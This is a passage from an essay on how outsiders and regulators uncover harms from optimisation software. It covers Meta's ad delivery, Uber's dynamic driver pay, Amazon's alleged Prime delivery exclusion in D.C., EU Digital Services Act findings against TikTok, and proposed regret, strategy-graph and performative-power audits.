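These weaknesses in the settlement's terms don't prove that Meta exploited them. To see what VRS did in practice, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of the same real-world ad, one with VRS and one without. VRS reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers then tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost less. The extra cost therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

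It is unclear whether Meta still runs VRS. The U.S. Department of Justice's public page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, is marked as updated in January 2025. Court oversight lasted only until 27 June 2026, as the department had announced when the parties agreed the targets. The federal government has little reason to ask for an extension, since it has turned against disparate-impact liability.

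European law offers another way to challenge unequal ad delivery. In France, the Defender of Rights, an independent public body that deals with discrimination, concluded in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated indirectly by sex. The finding didn't depend on intent, but the Defender could only recommend that Meta change its software, not order it to. The EU AI Act's duties for job-ad software don't start until December 2027.

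### Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the UK. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber hasn't disclosed the software's exact objective, although its chief executive told investors that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

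Uber drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, but not what the passenger pays, and Uber bars them from asking. One driver learned from a passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, but he couldn't tell whether that was typical.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues pooled the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The records came from access requests under data protection law, which Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made on the drivers' behalf. Worker Info Exchange also helped to design the study. A reply typically contained 40 to 45 files, with no number linking a payment to a trip, so the Oxford-led team matched payments to trips by time.

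| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per driver hour after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

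Pay fell by 14% when waiting time counts as work and by 3% when it doesn't, which suggests that most of the loss came from waiting. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of time drivers spent on a job, which fell from 60% to 53%. Had it stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have dropped by about 66p instead of £3.14. The pricing software may have had little to do with the extra waiting, because drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many more drivers. Recruiting them costs Uber little, since it doesn't pay drivers to wait.

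Uber had said publicly that its share of fares remained stable, and the mean of 25% supports that. But Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips. If it took 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share would be 25%, but it would keep £17 of the £50, or 34%. At a fixed 25%, it would keep £12.50. Drivers could not have discovered this difference from Uber's average, even if the average was accurate.

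The 38% rise in what Uber kept per hour should be read with more caution. The figure compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, because Uber's replies contained no usable fares for the year in between. Prices rose sharply over those years, so inflation could explain a good part of the increase if the figures aren't adjusted for it.

Dynamic pricing also coincided with a growing gap between drivers. Of the 114 with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. They didn't differ clearly in experience or hours worked, though the drivers whose hourly earnings rose tended to accept more of the trips Uber offered. The study wasn't designed to find differences by ethnicity or sex, and 96% of its drivers were men. Discrimination law may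 not cover this kind of inequality, because it requires a protected trait.

Drivers' experience also became less useful for predicting pay. Binns and colleagues trained a model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.84 for 2022, then −54 for 2023, the year the new system arrived. It scored 0.89 for 2024, after training on 2023 trips. Pay still followed a pattern, but drivers don't have the data the model used to learn it, which covered thousands of trips with over 60 details about each.

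### Uber's reply and the lawsuit

Uber told TaxiPoint, in *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), that it did "not recognise the figures". It said that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period of 2024, and that each driver gets a weekly summary showing what Uber and the driver received. The rise in total earnings doesn't answer the study's main finding, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. The weekly summary is an improvement, but it began only around the end of 2024 and gives no figures for individual trips.

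A better objection is that the study can't prove cause. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed around the same time. The 258 drivers were also a small, self-selected part of a workforce of about 100,000, and drivers unhappy with Uber may be more likely to request their data.

Outsiders have used drivers' records in the United States as well. *FairFare* (2025) pooled records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers who were campaigning for a new law. Passengers paid $24.71 on average and drivers received $13.60 (55%) before tips, although some of the rest went to fees. Binns and colleagues say the project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers more about a trip before they accept it.

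In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, including the UK. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the action challenges Uber's pay and allocation systems under Article 22 of the GDPR. Oxera, an economics consultancy that the claimants hired, estimates that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that real hourly pay has fallen by £3.44. The hourly figure is close to the Oxford one, but the two estimates may draw on some of the same drivers. A loss of £5,300 a year would be hard to dismiss as insignificant, so the case may depend on whether the court accepts the estimate and attributes the loss to the software.

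The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine on Uber in August 2026 doesn't settle this question, because it concerned automated systems that deactivated drivers' accounts (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Drivers know immediately when their account is closed, but they are much less likely to notice when their pay gradually falls.

The right of access works only if the company answers properly. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, Brahim Ben Ali, a former driver from near Lille, says Uber refused his requests or met them only in part. The EU's Platform Work Directive should eventually make platforms do some of this comparison themselves, but it doesn't apply in the UK.

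### Two postcodes in Washington

In December 2024 the District of Columbia sued Amazon over deliveries to two ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020. Both are low-income areas with mostly Black residents, according to *Lawsuit* (Hadero, 2024). The suit alleges that in mid-2022 Amazon imposed a delivery "exclusion" on them, under which it stopped using its own vans there and gave the parcels to slower carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon*, about 48,000 Prime members in the area kept paying the full $139 a year for a membership that promises fast delivery.

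Amazon says it was protecting its drivers after "specific and targeted acts" against them in the area, according to Feiner (2024). It also told Smart Cities Dive that customers see an estimated delivery time as they shop. Residents can see from that estimate when their own parcel will arrive, but not that people across the river get theirs sooner, or why. When customers complained, Amazon allegedly let them believe the slow service was a coincidence, as Axios reports in *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024).

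The suit relies on consumer protection law, as the law firm Kelley Drye notes in *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits*. The attorney general, Brian Schwalb, accepts that Amazon "has every right to make operational changes" but objects that it made this one secretly. Amazon could therefore be right about the danger to drivers and still lose. In principle, it could also have avoided the claim by telling customers about the exclusion, even though deliveries to the two postcodes would have been just as slow. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on any of this.

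### Whether software could draw the same map

If the allegation is true, someone at Amazon removed these residents from the area the company's vans could serve, and the route-planning software only carried out that decision.

An optimiser could produce the same result without any such decision. Suppose a delivery company's software assigns each district to whichever is cheaper, the company's own vans or a slower outside carrier that charges $3.00 a parcel. A van round costs $300 and delivers 150 parcels in district A, or $2.00 each, but only 90 in district B, or $3.33 each.

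| District and objective | Own van | Outside carrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lowest cost | $2.00 | $3.00 | Own van |
| B, lowest cost | $3.33 | $3.00 | Outside carrier |
| B, with a 50-cent penalty for slow delivery | $3.33 | $3.50 | Own van |
| B, with that penalty and 20 cents for the risk to drivers | $3.53 | $3.50 | Outside carrier |

In the last row, a difference of three cents a parcel moves the whole district to the slower service. If most people in district B are Black and most in district A are white, delivery speed will differ by race even though the software has no data on race. The slower service can also become permanent. If it discourages customers and orders in B fall to 75 a round, a van there would cost $4.00 a parcel, and the software would still choose the outside carrier even if the risk to drivers disappeared.

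The closest evidence that this can happen is the Facebook experiment that varied ad budgets, where a low-budget ad reached mostly men because women cost more to reach. In Washington, low demand seems an unlikely explanation because nearly half the people in the two postcodes were Prime members, though membership doesn't show how much they ordered.

The two versions would differ as legal cases. A company that had left the choice to software could truthfully tell customers that nobody had decided to exclude them, and investigators would find no such decision to put before a court. They would have to compare delivery times across the city, then rerun the software with different costs to see which cost mattered. The company might still have misled customers by charging them for fast delivery they weren't getting, especially if it kept doing so after they complained.

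### Who found the patterns

| Case | What one person could see | Who found the pattern | Main legal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads | The ads on their own screen | Academics who bought test ads | Housing discrimination law, settled in 2022 |
| Uber pay | Their own offers and earnings | Drivers who suspected it and academics who pooled their data | Data protection law, case pending |
| Amazon deliveries | Delivery times at their own address | Residents who noticed slow parcels and a public authority that investigated | Consumer law, outcome unclear |

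We found no public sign that an internal reviewer exposed any of these patterns. This is weaker evidence against internal review than it looks, because companies that catch a problem early usually fix it without telling anyone, and those cases would not appear in a table like this one. Amazon's case is also different because, if the allegations are true, people inside the company knew about the exclusion from the start, having ordered it themselves, so a human in the loop would have caused the harm.

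The law helped uncover unequal treatment more in some of these cases than in others. HUD suspected that Facebook's ad delivery was discriminatory before there was much public proof, and academics supplied the measurements. Data protection law gave Uber drivers their records, which researchers needed far more than an explanation of any one fare. A household in Washington has no comparable right to its neighbours' delivery times, and its own delivery times would not have been enough to reveal the boundary.

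## Whether audits of results can do the job

Outsiders uncovered the patterns in Facebook's ads and Uber's pay because they had a reason to look. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to look for harmful patterns every year, even if nobody has complained. Economists have proposed statistical tests for pricing software, and computer scientists have proposed a measure of how much a platform can change its users' behavior. None of these methods requires a person to approve individual posts or prices.

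### Duties that depend on size

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Five of the DSA's articles matter most for optimisers.

| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
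| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing its recommender system |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers who meet certain conditions |

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers risks that stem from a service's design or functioning, "including algorithmic systems". According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, the obligation to assess these risks "attaches to the machinery, not to individual posts". A company that had a person approve every post in a feed would still have to assess how the feed as a whole affects elections, public health or children.

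Article 38 lets users avoid profiling, but only if they know about the option and choose it. The experiment on X also suggests that switching off a ranking may not undo its effects. The option may be more useful to researchers, because it gives them a second feed on the same service to compare with the usual one.

Many backend optimisers are outside these rules. A platform with 44 million users has no duty to assess systemic risks, although another Verfassungsblog (2026) post notes that the DSA's general duty to protect minors applies to all platforms that minors can use. Online shops that sell only their own goods, parcel firms and suppliers of rent software aren't platforms, and the EU's top court has treated Uber's ride-hailing as a transport service. Of the systems discussed so far, the DSA's strictest rules clearly cover only the big social networks' feeds and ads and the largest online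 marketplaces' product rankings.

Amazon's store is one of those marketplaces. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the company asked the court to cancel the store's designation, or at least its duty to offer recommendations without profiling, and lost. Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", but it is doubtful whether this phrase includes the routing of Amazon's vans.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

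On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the DSA by failing to properly assess or reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

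This effect comes from the combination of videos in one person's feed. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Suppose a new account sees two dieting videos in every hundred, while an account that has lingered on them sees 40. A reviewer who judged the videos one at a time would approve all of them in both feeds.

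The investigators obtained internal documents and data and examined about 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and in how such systems are built. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Investigators can measure what a feed shows without understanding every calculation behind it, which helps answer the worry that modern ranking systems are too complicated to oversee.

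TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission says the company didn't analyse them properly. The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective because techniques for varying the feed don't reduce repetition enough, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the Commission, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the button stops working because the software gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something.

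The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. These changes concern what the software optimises for. They could make recommendations worse for some people, since users rarely state their preferences but produce viewing data with every video.

TikTok replied that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company says it gives users direct control over what they see. It can now examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission could then fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and this could happen in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok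 over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible during an investigation but prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests. Counting similar videos doesn't establish how much harm they cause. That would take an experiment, and TikTok apparently ran one. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok made a change intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld it from about 10% of its users, who served as a control group. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. The case shows why a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether such an experiment is acceptable, although it doesn't show that the change would have saved him.

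### The other findings of 2026

The Commission issued four other sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta under the DSA in 2026.

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations |
| 29 April | Meta | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
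| 24 July | TikTok | Public accounts of minors, including recommending their videos to strangers |

The two findings on addictive design suggest weaknesses in the companies' risk assessments. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Meta and night-time use. Both companies can easily measure this, so a lack of data doesn't explain the omissions. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook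 and Instagram was still open in November.

Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the findings on addictive design may not survive in court. A public authority can punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know in advance what it required. Articles 34 and 35 mention systemic risks and recommender systems, but they don't mention autoplay or endless scrolling. Morgan agrees that the harm is real, but he thinks the Commission should first have used its power to issue guidelines on reducing such risks, after a public consultation. He suspects it is using the findings as leverage in a negotiation.

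His argument seems stronger against the demand to switch off autoplay than against the later finding on rabbit holes, because Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the possible measures. Still, it points to a real trade-off. A general duty covers new designs but leaves companies guessing how much they have to do, while a law that named particular features would be clearer but would soon be out of date.

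The process is also slow. Morgan notes that the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's rabbit holes in about April 2028, later than Reuters suggests. Platforms change their ranking often, so by then TikTok may no longer use the version of the feed that the Commission is ruling on.

A rule about the objective itself might be quicker to enforce. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the proposal. The word "solely" could be a weakness, since a platform might comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight.

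### Auditors the platform pays

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, with safeguards against too close a relationship. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't stay for more than ten years. If the audit opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to say how it will respond.

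These rules protect the auditor's independence but don't supply a standard. An accountant can compare a company's cash with its bank statements, but an auditor of a feed has to decide whether a safeguard is "effective" without any agreed figure for how many dieting videos in a row are too many. The auditor may also depend on totals the company prepared, as Guidehouse did when it checked Meta's ad system.

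TikTok had already been through several yearly audits when the Commission announced its findings in 2026. The auditors may have reported the problem and TikTok may have failed to fix it, but the audits clearly weren't enough to make the feed lawful in the Commission's view.

Official assessments can also be too generous. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes an EU report that listed a wide range of risks, including to mental health and children, yet judged that the platforms' measures were working. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the findings of 2026. One likely reason is that a general survey has to rely largely on what companies write about themselves, while an investigation can demand internal documents and test the product.

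### What researchers can get

Article 40 lets researchers use data that is already public on a platform. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. The non-public data matters more for outcome audits because it could include the results of a platform's own experiments, although researchers can't use Article 40 to order new experiments.

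Platforms have resisted even the first kind. By October 2025 the Commission had issued preliminary findings against four platforms over researchers' access, according to EU Reporter (2025). It objected that TikTok's and Meta's burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Companies do have a legitimate reason for some of the access procedures, which is to protect users' privacy.

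Incomplete data can be worse than a small sample, because collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts (5%) are harmful. If a platform leaves out 100 posts, including 40 harmful ones it has since deleted, a researcher will find 10 harmful posts among the remaining 900, or about 1%.

The DSA can also produce results without a fine. The case against TikTok originally included advertising transparency, but the Commission closed that part in December 2025 after the company made binding commitments (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding*).

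### Measuring regret

Economists can say what a seller would do if it were competing, which gives an auditor of prices an easier starting point than an auditor of a feed, who has to decide what counts as harm. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses this benchmark to design a test that works from a seller's own data and doesn't require evidence of an agreement between sellers.

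The test measures regret, which is the extra profit the best fixed alternative would have earned. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the basic formula, which for a shop becomes:

regret per period = (total profit from the best single price − total profit actually earned) ÷ number of periods

The two shops from the pricing example show how it works. Each shop's sales are 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and the goods cost nothing to supply. An auditor of shop A would proceed as follows:

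1. Collect A's prices, sales and costs for each period, along with the probability that its software gave to each price.
2. Estimate what A would have earned at every other price, with shop B's price in that period unchanged.
3. Find the single price with the highest total profit and subtract what A actually earned.
4. Compare the result with a tolerance that allows for chance and for the time software needs to learn.

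| Price at both shops | A's profit | A's best alternative | Profit from it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3.33 | £22.22 | None | £22.22 | £0 |
| £4.00 | £24.00 | £3.50 | £24.50 | £0.50 |
| £5.00 | £25.00 | £3.75 | £28.13 | £3.13 |

At the competitive price, A can't gain by changing its price, so it has no regret. At £5, it gives up £3.13 each period. A competent seller would do that only if it expected to lose more later by cutting its price, for example because B's software punished price cuts. Low regret is therefore evidence of competitive conduct, and regret that stays high needs an explanation.

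This test would flag the two shops even if their programs had learned to charge £5 without any contact, which section 1 of the Sherman Act probably allows. A regulator wouldn't have to read any price recommendations or prove what anyone intended.

Step 2 is the difficult one, because nobody can observe what A would have earned at a price it didn't charge. The software can solve this by occasionally trying other prices at random. If it charges £3.75 in 50 randomly chosen periods out of 1,000, the average profit in those 50 is a fair estimate of what £3.75 would have earned on average across all 1,000. The 2024 version of the test required the software to give every price some chance of being chosen. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. When the data are inconclusive, its auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the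 records, so a seller can't pass by keeping poor records.

### A stricter version of regret

Comparing a seller's prices with one fixed price can miss a problem when conditions change. For example, a hypothetical shop's software charges £5 on busy days and £3 on quiet days, with equal numbers of each.

| Price | Profit on a busy day | Profit on a quiet day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 every day | £20 | £20 | £20 |
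| £4 every day | £34 | £12 | £23 |
| £5 every day | £30 | £5 | £17.50 |
| £5 when busy, £3 when quiet | £30 | £20 | £25 |

No single price would have earned more than the shop's average of £25, so the shop passes the basic test. But it would have averaged £27 if it had charged £4 whenever it charged £5. Both proposals therefore use calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which measures how much the seller could have gained by replacing each price it used with another.

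The stricter measure also makes manipulation harder. Hartline and colleagues showed in 2025 that an opponent can lead software that satisfies only the basic test to charge prices above the competitive level. Hartline explains that, in general, a rival that commits to a strategy first has some advantage over any competent learner, but it can get no more than that from software with low swap regret.

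### How a seller could pass or fail wrongly

The audit's result depends heavily on how much regret the auditor tolerates. If both shops charge £4, each gives up only 50p, or about 2% of its profit, yet customers pay 20% more than the competitive price. An auditor who ignored regret of up to 50p would pass both shops.

A very low tolerance would fail honest sellers whose software is still learning. Hartline gives a guarantee for one standard method, in which regret is on average no more than:

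2 × highest possible profit × √(ln(number of prices) ÷ number of periods)

If a shop chooses among 15 prices and can earn at most £30 a period, this limit is 99p after 10,000 periods and falls to 50p only after about 39,000. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would take about four and a half months to reach 50p. This is a worst-case limit, and software usually learns faster in a stable market. But the guarantee assumes that the shop finds out what every other price would have earned, which real shops don't.

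High regret can also come from incompetence. If shop B charges £3.33 and shop A charges only £2, A's regret is £3.56, which is more than it would have in a cartel, even though its low price benefits customers. An auditor therefore needs to check whether the better price was lower or higher than the one the shop charged.

A dishonest seller might exaggerate its costs, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. If both shops charge £5 and A claims each item costs it £2.50, then £5 becomes A's most profitable price and its regret disappears. The auditor would need to check invoices or cap the claimed cost at what is reasonable for the industry. Software suppliers and small shops might find the record-keeping expensive. No regulator appears to have used the test in a real case.

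In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that tests that look only at whether prices are too high can't detect some forms of coordination.

### Asking the software what it would do

A price history shows only what happened. If two competing sellers never cut their prices, the record contains no punishment for a price cut, even though the threat of one may be what keeps prices high. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes that an auditor take a frozen copy of each seller's software and test what it would charge after every possible combination of recent prices.

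The auditor can then draw the answers as a map, with an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that would follow. In a simple case, the two kinds of software might respond like this:

| Prices in the last period | Next prices, competitive software | Next prices, collusive software |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | Both low | Both high |
| One high, one low | Both low | Both low |
| Both low | Both low | Both high |

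The competitive software goes straight to low prices, whatever the starting prices. The collusive software keeps prices high, but if one seller undercuts the other, both charge low prices for a period, as a punishment, before returning to high ones. On the map, nearly every path back to high prices passes through this punishment period.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn started with a game of two sellers and three prices, small enough to examine all 101 possible stable pairs of strategies. They used these pairs to choose several measures of the map's shape, such as the largest number of routes that pass through one point. Then they trained 1,800 pairs of programs with the same Q-learning method and 15 prices as Calvano and colleagues. Three of the measures correlated with how far profits exceeded the competitive level, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.67. The two strongest measures also worked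 with a different learning method.

Each of those correlations accounts for about a third to just under half of the variation in profits. That is enough to help a regulator decide which companies to investigate, but not to prove that a particular company's prices are too high.

With this method, the auditor doesn't need costs, sales, past prices or an estimate of the competitive price, so sellers would gain nothing by exaggerating their costs. But the auditor does need access to every seller's software, and the number of questions grows quickly with the number of sellers. Two sellers with 15 prices each require 225 questions, while four require 50,625. Software that keeps learning may also behave differently a week later from the frozen copy the auditor tested.

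The measures miss one kind of collusion. If the software would respond to a price cut by charging low prices for ever, most of the map leads to low prices, so it looks competitive even while the sellers are charging high prices. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 pairs of strategies that the measures classed as competitive contained this kind of hidden collusion. This may matter less in practice, since the programs trained by Calvano and colleagues never punished a price cut permanently.

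### How far a platform can move people

Regret compares a seller's profit with what it could have earned, so it says nothing directly about harm to anyone else. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a measure that starts with the people affected. In *Performative Power*, they define a platform's power as the most it could change its users' behaviour, on average, by changing its own system:

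performative power = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the platform made change f. E is the expected value, which averages over chance, and Σ is the sum over all users. The auditor must choose which changes to consider and how to measure distance.

Suppose the behaviour is which search result a person clicks, and the distance is 1 if the click changes and 0 if it doesn't. A search engine is considering three changes for 100 users:

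| Change | Users who would click something else | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| New font | 1 | 0.01 |
| Swap the first two results | 25 | 0.25 |
| Put a shopping box at the top | 35 | 0.35 |

Its performative power over these changes is 0.35. Performative power measures how much individual users' clicks change, even if the totals don't. If swapping two results moved 20 users from site A to site B and another 20 from B to A, each site's total would stay the same, but the average distance would be 0.40. An experiment that compares totals gives only a minimum for performative power, because nobody can observe the same person using both versions at the same moment.

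The measure can be used without agreeing on which market a company is in, a question that can take years in a competition case. It also doesn't depend on whether the software has learned to influence people or its designers wanted it to.

*An Engine, Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the order of online search results affects what people click. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, imitating changes a search engine could make. Moving Google's top result down by one place reduced its clicks by roughly 40%. The paper connects this to the EU's Google Shopping case, in which the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service over competitors'. Websites that can lose this many clicks have a strong interest in how the ranking works, even if no searcher notices the change.

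This is a large effect on clicks, but changing which link people click is much easier than changing their opinions. Feed experiments produced large changes in what people saw but much smaller ones in their attitudes, so a platform's performative power depends heavily on which behaviour the auditor measures. Performative power also measures what a platform could do, not what it has done, so a search engine with a high score might be using its power to put the best result first.

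Even so, performative power might be a better trigger for oversight than the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. A service with 30 million users who follow almost every recommendation could have more influence than one with 50 million who ignore most of them. But someone would have to run the experiment before anyone knew whether the rules applied.

### Data, access and cost

| Method | Data | Access | Baseline | Who pays |
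|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA independent audit | Risk assessments, tests and internal records | Inside the company | The duties in the Act | The platform |
| Commission investigation | Internal documents and, for TikTok, about 20,000 videos | Legal powers to demand information | Not public in the TikTok case | The Commission, partly from a fee on the largest platforms |
| Regret audit | Prices, sales, costs and the probability of each price | The seller's records | The seller's best alternative price | Undecided, though sellers would have to keep the records |
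| Strategy audit | Answers to every combination of recent prices | A frozen copy of each seller's software | Typical shapes of competitive and collusive strategies | Undecided |
| Performative power | Behaviour before and after a change | The platform's own system, or volunteers' browsers | Behaviour under the current design | Researchers, so far |

Who pays for audits affects which ones happen. Platforms can afford a yearly audit but have an interest in a favourable one. Academics are more independent, but their grants run out, and a platform can break their browser extensions by redesigning its website. The Commission's fee may be the best compromise, because the largest platforms pay for supervision without choosing who does it. Officials say that even with that money, they took two and a half years to build the tools they used on TikTok.

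Auditing a parcel firm's results would be simpler, because the firm already records when each van reaches each address. But the Digital Services Act doesn't require the firm to compare late deliveries by district or to give an auditor the records.
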